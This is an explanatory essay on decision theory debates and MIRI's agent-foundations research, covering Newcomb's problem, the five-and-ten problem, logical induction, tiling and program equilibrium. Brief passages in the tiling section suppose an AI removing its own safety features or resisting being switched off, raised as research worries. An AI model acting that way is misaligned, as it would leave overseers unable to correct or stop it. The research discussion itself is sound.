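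Arbital argues that CDT also makes a factual mistake. Suppose that two-thirds of people take one box, and that a CDT agent that doesn't yet know its own decision uses this figure as the probability that the million is there. It calculates that two-boxing is worth about $667,667, but when it takes both boxes, it gets only $1,000. A causal theorist can reply that the agent should lower the probability as it becomes clear that it will two-box, which makes the estimate accurate without changing the advice. This reply works for Newcomb's problem, but less well in cases like Death in Damascus, where the agent's preference changes each time it revises its estimate.

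The 2019 exchange ended in a conflict between two principles. One is that a correct theory shouldn't tell its followers to abandon it, which CDT sometimes does. The other is that you should never choose an act that is certain to make things worse, and FDT violates this principle in MacAskill's bomb case. The participant sympathetic to CDT cared more about the second principle, but had only intuition to support it. They pointed out that moral philosophers don't usually reject utilitarianism just because it may advise people not to think like utilitarians. The comparison is fair, because people may distrust someone who would break any promise to do more good, much as Parfit's driver distrusts someone who won't pay. The defender of MIRI's work answered that following "never make things worse" as a general policy does make things worse. That is true by the standard used to judge policies, but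 the other participant was judging acts.

### What should we build into an AI?

Hardly anyone thinks we should build an AI that always does what CDT recommends. But this doesn't count against CDT as a criterion of rightness, since building an AI is itself an act, which under CDT is judged by its effects.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If you are writing the program that both will run, you should make it cooperate, because each then gets 2 instead of 1. A causal theorist can agree, because what you write causes both choices. If the copies already exist and you can change only one, you should make it defect. Soares and Fallenstein accept that CDT gets this right. Garfinkel notes that the best algorithm for a prisoner's dilemma depends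 on whether you imagine changing one player or both.

The disagreement returns when two teams that think alike each build an AI, and neither the teams nor the AIs can influence or inspect each other. A designer who follows CDT will make her AI defect, while one who follows FDT may make hers cooperate, because she expects the other team's reasoning to lead to the same design. Asking what to build therefore doesn't favour either theory, because the designers need a decision theory to answer the question.

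It is also unclear how much a correct theory would help them. Garfinkel gave less than a 10% chance that research into which decision theory is correct would help prevent large-scale accidental harm from AI. Causal and evidential theorists already agree on how a given program will behave and how much money it will make, and he doubted that settling what an agent *should* do would show a designer which programs are dangerous. He was more hopeful about studying how algorithms perform, although he thought the results would depend heavily on which alternatives one compares. MacAskill expects the best program for an AI to be messy and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

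Soares and Fallenstein wanted a criterion of rightness, an exact account of what makes a decision the best one, which is also what the philosophers are looking for. They never intended anyone to run an ideal decision procedure, which they say would be impossible. But they thought that people who can't state what makes a decision best are probably not ready to design practical methods that aim at it. They also thought that testing would not be enough. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, though it doesn't show that the missing account has to be FDT.

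## How did decision theory shape MIRI's research?

From 2013, MIRI's main research aim was to describe ideal reasoning for a program that is part of the world it reasons about, a subject MIRI called "agent foundations". One of the central questions was what would happen if a program gave an output that it will not in fact give. This question came directly from the debate over Newcomb's problem.

### What the researchers wanted to define

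Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that, given a description of any environment and an agent in it, identifies the best act available to that agent. Picking the act with the highest expected utility requires working out what would happen under each one. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, the agent will take only one of those acts, so the procedure needs a rule for describing situations that will never occur.

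They argued that evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't provide a good rule, because it relies on probabilities conditional on each act, and these are undefined for an act the agent certainly won't perform. Adding some randomness doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent will almost certainly choose a poor act, and will choose the best one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Choosing the best act is then evidence of damage, and the agent would afterwards pay to have itself reset. EDT may therefore rank the best act below the poor one, even though the best act itself does no harm.

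Judea Pearl's version of causal decision theory (CDT) needs a causal graph with a single node for the agent's act. In a real machine, many transistors produce that act, and they heat up as they calculate. A graph that leaves out the transistors may not show that one act takes so much calculation that the machine could overheat.

The researchers also considered letting the AI solve the problem by improving its own way of deciding. Their Retro Blackmail case was meant to show why this might fail. If a blackmailer already has a CDT agent's original code, the agent makes sure that it will pay. It expects the blackmailer to release a virus either way, and refusing would then cost it $50 million more than paying. Depending on how one draws the graph, it might even spend $49 million to avoid being turned into an agent that refuses.

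Soares and Fallenstein took two ideas from Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). The first was to choose a whole policy instead of a single act. A version of CDT that chooses policies refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer who predicts its response. But it still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer predicts its response from a copy of its original code, because nothing it does now can affect that copy. To handle that case, they used the second idea, which is to suppose that the algorithm has a different output everywhere that someone runs it or reasons about it. They called such suppositions "logical counterfactuals", the usual forum name for counterpossibles.

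As with TDT, nobody knew how to draw a graph of everything that depends on an algorithm. A program would even have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine when it was rewritten in a different programming language.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Soares and Fallenstein also described a version of UDT that needs no graph. Like the proof-searching agents that face a predictor they can simulate, it starts with the best possible outcome and adopts the first policy for which it can prove a statement like "if my policy is to refuse, I lose nothing". In Retro Blackmail, where the best outcome is to lose nothing, the agent finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome. It does find one for refusing, because the proof identifies the copy that the blackmailer studies and shows that it would refuse too.

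The problem comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. An agent that can prove things about its own program may therefore prove something useless about an act it won't perform.

The "five and ten" problem is the simplest example. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program, which works like this:

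1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y".
2. If one of these proofs has x greater than y, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

This can still go wrong. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose S has a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has such a proof, S is true.

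In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The theorem applies here, so S has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. The agent has made no logical mistake. Its proof of S leads it to take the $5, which makes S true.

An agent can avoid this by looking for the best outcome first, as Soares and Fallenstein's does. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI showed that their agent chooses correctly when reasoning about itself. If it proved that it would not take some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would then take the act, which contradicts the first proof. So as long as its axioms are consistent, it can't find such a proof.

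But the method still fails as a general definition of the best choice. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which would be best for a program that always answers "Low". We can easily prove that this program never answers "Medium", and therefore that if it did, the result would be worth 3. So the method may name Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether a program this simple counts as an agent, or whether we would also have to ask what is best for a rock with "Low" written on it.

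The method has two more practical limits. It requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do. And if the environment is random, there may be no proof of what an action will lead to. The agent would then need to calculate expected utility given that its program has a certain output, which brings back the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero. To get further, MIRI needed a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts.

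### Betting on theorems

Soares thought that one could see the whole problem of AI as a problem of logical uncertainty. Bensinger quotes his explanation in *Comment on decision theory*. In it, a function f takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an action that makes f large, even though it can't calculate f exactly. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain how to estimate f, and a decision theory would specify which function f should be, since "if the AI takes this action" can mean several things.

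In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published "Logical Induction", probably the best-known technical result of the programme. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if it turns out to be true, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 30%. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. They buy and sell each day as a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems.

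A *logical inductor* is a way of setting the prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the market keeps charging $0.20 for a share in each statement that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, but only a tenth of these statements are true. A trader that sells these shares gains $0.10 per share on average, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach $0.10, unless some quick method predicts the digits better.

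Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. They also showed that the single requirement about traders has many consequences. In the long run, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a series of theorems can be generated quickly, a logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities as fast as they can be written down, often long before anyone could prove them. It also learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately. This was an advance over standard probability theory, which doesn't allow for logical uncertainty.

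But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski describes the result as "bounded rationality", in which an agent avoids inconsistencies that are easy to recognize but isn't perfectly rational.

Logical induction did not solve the five and ten problem either. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate what it would get by taking the $10, and the prices wrongly imply that this would be a disaster. The agent takes the $5 instead. Bets on what would happen if it took the $10 are then called off, so the traders who made the bad forecast lose nothing. If the agent never takes the $10, these bets never settle, and the forecast can stay wrong.

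One remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally, so that these bets are settled. But the agent then learns only what happens when it acts at random. In one version of the Troll Bridge problem, a troll destroys a bridge whenever an agent crosses it as a random experiment, and does nothing if the agent crosses deliberately. An agent that has crossed only at random has seen the bridge collapse every time, so it never crosses deliberately. The cosmic-ray case goes wrong for the same reason.

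A logical inductor also keeps learning from each new proof, while an agent using UDT relies on beliefs from before it learned certain things. Logical induction includes no rule for how far back the agent should go.

### From Omega to embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant reframed the programme in *Embedded Agency* (2019), first published online in 2018 as an illustrated series. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence and is made of the same material as everything else in it.

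Most theories of rational choice describe someone like Alexei. One example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is larger than any environment it considers, so it never has to think about a world that contains AIXI. The five and ten problem is trivial for Alexei because the rules of the game specify what each button does, including the ones he won't press, while Emmy has no rules that specify what each of her possible actions would do.

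Demski and Garrabrant divided Emmy's difficulties into four areas:

- **Decision theory:** how she can compare her options when she is part of the world and will take only one of them.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can represent a world that is bigger than she is and includes her.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing sight of her goals.
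- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep parts of her own mind from working against her.

Omega mattered much less in *Embedded Agency*, where a predictor with a copy of the agent's program is just one of the things an agent may find in the world that contains it. Readers who thought Newcomb's problem too far-fetched to matter could still see that any real AI will be a physical object that has to reason about itself. But decision theory had become one of four areas, and the paper mainly described open problems.

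### Did MIRI want an AI that runs FDT?

Bensinger said MIRI was doing this work because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and cooperation pointed to "holes or anomalies" in the best current understanding of good reasoning. He denied that MIRI was doing it "in order to make sure that AGI systems are decision-theoretic". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

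He compared decision theory to probability theory. Someone might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities through trial and error, just as humans evolved without anyone understanding the mathematics. But the builder would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the cause when one went wrong. Similarly, designing a rocket is very different from discovering the law of gravity, but it goes much better if you know the law. Bensinger has also said that MIRI's main worry was never that someone would mistakenly believe in CDT and build it into an AI.

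This fits Soares and Fallenstein's insistence that nobody would run their ideal procedure. But the choice of theory also mattered to them more directly, since in the Retro Blackmail story an AI loses money because it started out with CDT. Wei Dai similarly recalls that people at the Singularity Institute feared early on that an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs, with catastrophic results.

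Yudkowsky discussed this danger in 2018 with Michael Cohen, who was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would turn out well even if it followed CDT. Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. An agent that follows a theory like functional decision theory (FDT) could predictably reject anything below $9.99. A CDT agent would treat this as a fixed fact about its opponent and offer $9.99. Building a successor wouldn't help the CDT agent, because it would expect the opponent to treat the successor the same way.

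Cohen answered that the first very powerful AI could prevent anyone from building a rival, and so would have nobody to bargain with. Another participant suggested that the successor could hide its origins. These are good replies for an AI that gets far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky himself thought that CDT might be good enough for a first AI with a limited task, if it couldn't freely rewrite itself and thought only about things close to it in space and time. He still wanted its builders to understand the better theory, so they would know which kinds of thinking to prevent. He said he would trust a programmer who chose a simple sorting method over a complicated one only if the programmer understood both.

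Some forum users have since discussed whether to give an AI a decision theory directly. In the comments on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, one participant thought that telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, to do exactly what FDT says would be "probably dangerously suboptimal", because nobody has solved decision theory. The participant preferred to tell Claude what a good theory should achieve and why that matters.

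### Would any of it apply to real AI?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012. He objected, among other things, that the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought advanced AI that worked this way could be very useful and much safer than the agents the Institute was planning for.

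Yudkowsky replied that a program recommending plans for harder problems still has to rank them by their consequences, and that people couldn't check those plans as easily as they can check a route. His reply is a stronger reason to care about how a machine works out what would happen if someone followed a plan than to care about Newcomb's problem, because a tool that only gives advice has fewer occasions to bargain with someone who is predicting its choices.

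Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, had reservations about agent foundations when it first funded MIRI in 2016. In 2017 it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly had praised the work on logical induction. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy was now more confident that the research might be extremely valuable.

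Safety researchers who worked on machine learning raised another objection. In an online discussion, one of them said that UDT and logical induction do little to explain AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and expected them to explain little about the first powerful AI systems either. The researcher thought those systems would probably be messy products of deep learning and would arrive before anyone had finished the theory. This researcher hoped to make them safe by more direct methods and then use them to help with agent foundations.

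One defender of the programme answered that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory had a lot to do with how people built systems such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The defender thought a theory of embedded agents might become as useful if it were equally successful. Another suggested that an ideal reasoner might be like the Carnot engine, an imaginary engine that sets the limit on any real engine's efficiency. The critic wasn't sure that reasoning has an ideal of this kind, and doubted that researchers would find it and put it to use in time.

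The critics were right about how AI would develop. Engineers built today's large language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a theory of counterpossibles. That doesn't refute MIRI's claim that people who build AI this way don't understand what they're building, since MIRI expected that someone could build powerful AI without that understanding and thought this was the danger. But it does mean the theory could help only if somebody finished it and found a way to apply it to neural networks, and nobody had done either.

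### MIRI gives up the programme

For some years MIRI invested heavily in decision theory research. It opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion, in November 2014, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Around 2017 it also began research in other directions, most of which it kept secret. Soares reported at the end of 2020 that this newer work had largely failed.

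MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute's top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to make advanced AI safe in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt its development for a very long time.

The agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available, because AI was advancing too fast. MIRI didn't say that the problems were unimportant or that the critics had been right about them. Before deciding to part ways, it had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own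 funds.

A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found this odd, because if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, people would need to do something useful with the extra time, and this research seemed an obvious candidate. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf was glad that the research existed but said that MIRI's leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Another commenter had first thought the split a serious mistake, but decided after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation that had little hope for their work.

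Supporters set up a group called AFFINE to apply for grants for several of the former staff, but it received only small amounts. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for more than a month and had opened a page where readers could fund his research directly. He planned to continue working on agent foundations and to do more of it in public. Secret research had left him feeling burned out, and he thought it had slowed the work because outsiders couldn't respond to it. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what.

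MIRI did not return to decision theory. According to a copy of its research page that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026, MIRI's focus was trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. In autumn 2026, it was giving away copies of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and publishing a memo on China's attitude to international agreements about AI.

The field has continued on a small scale elsewhere. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, the third in a series, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 with room for about 35 people.

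### Will an agent keep its own decision theory?

Demski's main project since leaving has been what he calls "tiling". A property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor. If an AI's safety features don't tile, the AI may remove them. The same mathematics might help people work out when they can trust an AI, or when an AI would let them switch it off.

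UDT's supporters had long argued that an agent following it would have no reason to rewrite itself, unlike one that follows CDT, but nobody seems to have published a proof of this, known as a tiling theorem. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says its writer knew of no such theorem for UDT, and so doesn't treat UDT's stability as established. Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle there too, because such an agent can't generally prove that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true things.

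Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoided this obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities. Their first theorem is about UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without any rewriting. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

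Demski and colleagues did not find this very satisfying. An agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision, whereas any real agent has to do some new thinking in each situation it reaches. They therefore turned to UDT1, which chooses one act at a time. This required the stronger assumption that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately.

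This assumption fails in the kind of game that led Dai to correct UDT1, where an agent gets paid only if its separate choices fit together. An agent using UDT1 may settle for the smaller prize because it expects to aim for that prize in its other choice too.

Demski and colleagues admit that their proof relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent considers its own decisions good. They then look for weaker conditions, and say that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. The results support the claim that UDT is stable under ideal conditions, but they don't yet show why a realistic agent should trust itself.

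In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the view that UDT doesn't really conflict with CDT and EDT because it evaluates policies while they evaluate acts. He thinks this view misses that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose. He also proposes defining a decision problem as something you can plug a decision procedure into to see what happens. You can plug any procedure into Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but you can't plug CDT into the smoking lesion, because everyone who follows CDT will smoke, and the statistics in the story then can't be true of them.

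UDT does best if an agent's beliefs match how the problem works and you judge procedures by their average results. But applying UDT requires a prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. Demski calls this "a real cost" of UDT. The problem is worse for an agent that learns to think in new concepts, because its prior may not cover them.

### Wei Dai's doubts

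Dai has become less confident in UDT, the theory he invented. In his 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track". He thought MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought uncovers many new problems, where before there had been one big dispute between EDT and CDT.

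Some of the problems on Dai's list concern people. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and can treat the connection between its decisions and someone else's as a mathematical question. People don't have their source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about such connections. UDT also turns some questions about probability into questions about preference. If you don't know which of several identical observers you are, your decision under UDT depends on how much you care about what happens to each of them. Dai wasn't sure that this is correct or where those preferences would come from.

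Other problems arise when several agents reason about each other. For example, a few CDT agents hidden among many UDT agents do better than the UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma. A LessWrong commenter had found this weakness in TDT, and Dai asked what it implies.

He was also concerned about "commitment races", in which each agent tries to commit itself before the others do. Vladimir Slepnev had described a simple case in 2011. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, they get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which leaves it with $1 and the person with $9. Agents that know predicting well can put them at a disadvantage may hurry to commit before they have thought things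 through, or avoid finding out what the others will do. The agent learns the other player's number by calculating it, so to avoid this outcome it would have to be updateless about calculations too, and Dai didn't know how to achieve that.

As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell whether it is going well. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought interviews him about whether people need to understand this before they can trust AI to answer questions that matter for the distant future.

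Dai would ideally like an AI to work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, though he sees a serious risk that it would do bad philosophy and get the answer subtly wrong. Yudkowsky rejected this plan in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they take too much computing power. A builder who doesn't know the right procedure can't be confident that the AI is using it.

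## What other AI research came out of these debates?

While MIRI was trying to describe how a single agent should reason about itself, other researchers asked how several agents would treat each other if they were similar or could predict one another. Some studied programs that can read each other's code, and others studied agents that will never have contact. More recently, researchers have tested how real AI systems handle Newcomblike problems.

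### Programs that can read each other

Two computer programs in a prisoner's dilemma can check how alike they are if each can read the other's code, whereas two people can only guess. Game theorists studied this long before LessWrong existed. In the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players as machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, although he still thought cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

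Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed this into a general theory. He had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as the programs that place bids on eBay. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and both submit this one:

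- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two programs cooperate. If either person submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither person can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

The method also works for other games. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least her minimum payoff, which is the lowest the other players can hold her to however well she responds. Each program plays its part in the outcome if all the programs' texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs. Game theorists already had similar theorems for repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds deters players from deviating, but Tennenholtz's programs need only one round. *Program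 Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) extended the model to more general kinds of program and reduced players' payoffs according to how long their programs run.

None of this requires a new decision theory. The program you submit causes the other program's response, because the other program reads it. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who expects the other person to submit Tennenholtz's program should therefore submit it too.

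The scheme's weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one copy, the copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. If each program instead runs the other to see what it does, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

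### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proofs instead of simulations. Their program "FairBot" cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it, so no program can exploit it.

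It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. His proof uses Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic can prove S if it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

Suppose two people each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

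1. By the way the programs work, if B is provable then A is true, and if A is provable then B is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, A and B are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Each program therefore has a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The two texts don't have to be the same, so the programs can be in different programming languages, and can even use different axioms if those axioms have enough in common.

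In the five and ten problem, Löb's theorem leads an agent to take the smaller bill. The theorem helps the FairBots because they look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. If two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both will defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, though it may sound like decency. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, with a small chance of causing an outbreak in a hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, but nobody would cooperate in return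 by infecting their friends.

An improved program, "PrudentBot", cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everybody fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

For that test, PrudentBot must add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To cooperate with its own copy, it must prove that the copy defects against a program that always defects. The copy defects because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that it lacks a proof of something, since this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible.

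| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against the same program written differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

No program can do best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that cooperates with every other program but not with that one. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be the best choice and did not find one. They say their results do not yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the programs need perfect copies of each other's code and calculations that may be impossibly long.

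Later work made the idea more practical. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 (cited in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022). Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gave a way for programs to simulate each other without an endless loop. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. If that probability is 1%, two such programs run about 100 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright. Each of the others then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. However, simulating programs can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem only if they share a source of random numbers.

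Game theorists provided the setting, the idea of an equilibrium between programs, and the solution for exact copies, while the forum community contributed the proof that different programs can cooperate. Barasz and colleagues developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, thanked LessWrong readers for comments, and named Gary Drescher's book among their inspirations. Their result has since returned to mainstream computer science in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine-learning paper that repeats the FairBot proof in an appendix.

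### Helping strangers you will never meet

Programs need some contact to read each other's code, but Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents can have reason to cooperate without any.

He began with a version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people each send in a letter, C or D. Anyone who sends C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, and anyone who sends D gets $5. The organiser tells them he chose them because they think alike about such problems. Each person gets $38 if they all send C and $5 if they all send D.

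Sending D leaves you $5 better off whatever the others do. But under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should send C if doing so raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than 2.5. That is an increase of about 13 percentage points in each person's chance of cooperating.

Oesterheld doesn't think that people on Earth are often so closely correlated, and they usually know too much about each other. In one of his stories, you are about to mail in your choice to cooperate when a postal worker, a nearly flawless predictor, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you switch to defecting. The other players hear similar news and do the same, which leaves everyone worse off than if they hadn't been told.

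We know nothing about the individual decisions of beings in distant parts of the universe, so nothing of this kind breaks the correlation. If the universe is large enough, or if there are many universes, some of those beings probably think about cooperation much as we do. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a fascinating world full of misery that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. With these numbers, the first agent should help if doing so raises the number of equally large favours she expects from others by more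 than 0.01.

She may be able to help agents who can do nothing for her, and get help from others who reason as she does but gain nothing from her. Oesterheld concludes that all these agents should pursue the same weighted combination of everyone's goals. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future AIs reason well about decision theory. People who reject his argument could support most of this for other reasons.

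Oesterheld's argument fails under CDT because nothing we do affects distant civilisations. Binding yourself in advance doesn't help much either, since under CDT that makes sense only if it will influence later copies or predictions, and distant agents are not copies of your future self. Oesterheld thinks a weaker version could work under CDT if quantum events split the world into many branches, because your future selves in those branches would all come from you.

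People who reject CDT can still doubt that the correlations are strong enough. An agent whose thinking closely matches yours may also share your values, which would leave you nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents can make decisions in the same way and still want different things, just as each player in the donation game wants money in a different bank account. This is plausible for the game, where the organiser has told the players that they think alike, but nobody can tell us that about aliens. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) has a harder task than an evidential theorist, because she needs to know that the distant agent's choice depends on the same decision function as hers.

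Oesterheld's argument also requires the other agents to judge acts by their consequences, care about what happens in our part of the universe, and have values that we can discover and serve. He looks to biological and cultural evolution for clues about those values, but says he has only weak evidence. Nobody will ever find out whether a distant agent reciprocated, so experience can't correct a mistaken estimate of the correlation.

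Philosophers had discussed the basic argument for cooperating with someone who thinks like you before Hofstadter named it in 1983. Oesterheld cites Lawrence Davis (1977) and Terry Horgan (1981) as examples. The idea of applying the argument to distant civilisations came from the forum. In a 2009 comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that AI designers "in distant parts of Reality" might be having the same discussion, and that their decisions could be correlated with ours. Oesterheld developed such remarks into a research programme.

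He published the paper with the Foundational Research Institute, the predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. People now call the subject "evidential cooperation in large worlds". CLR's *Overview* lists work on it from 2017 to 2025, including a formal model and studies of whether human choices are correlated with those of AIs, but also states that the subject "is not currently one of our research priorities".

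Oesterheld went on to work with Vincent Conitzer, who directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. They study how game theory changes when the players are AIs, which people can copy, simulate and inspect. This research includes their work on programs that read each other's code and on bets that exploit followers of causal decision theory (CDT), neither of which depends on how large the universe is.

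### Racing to commit

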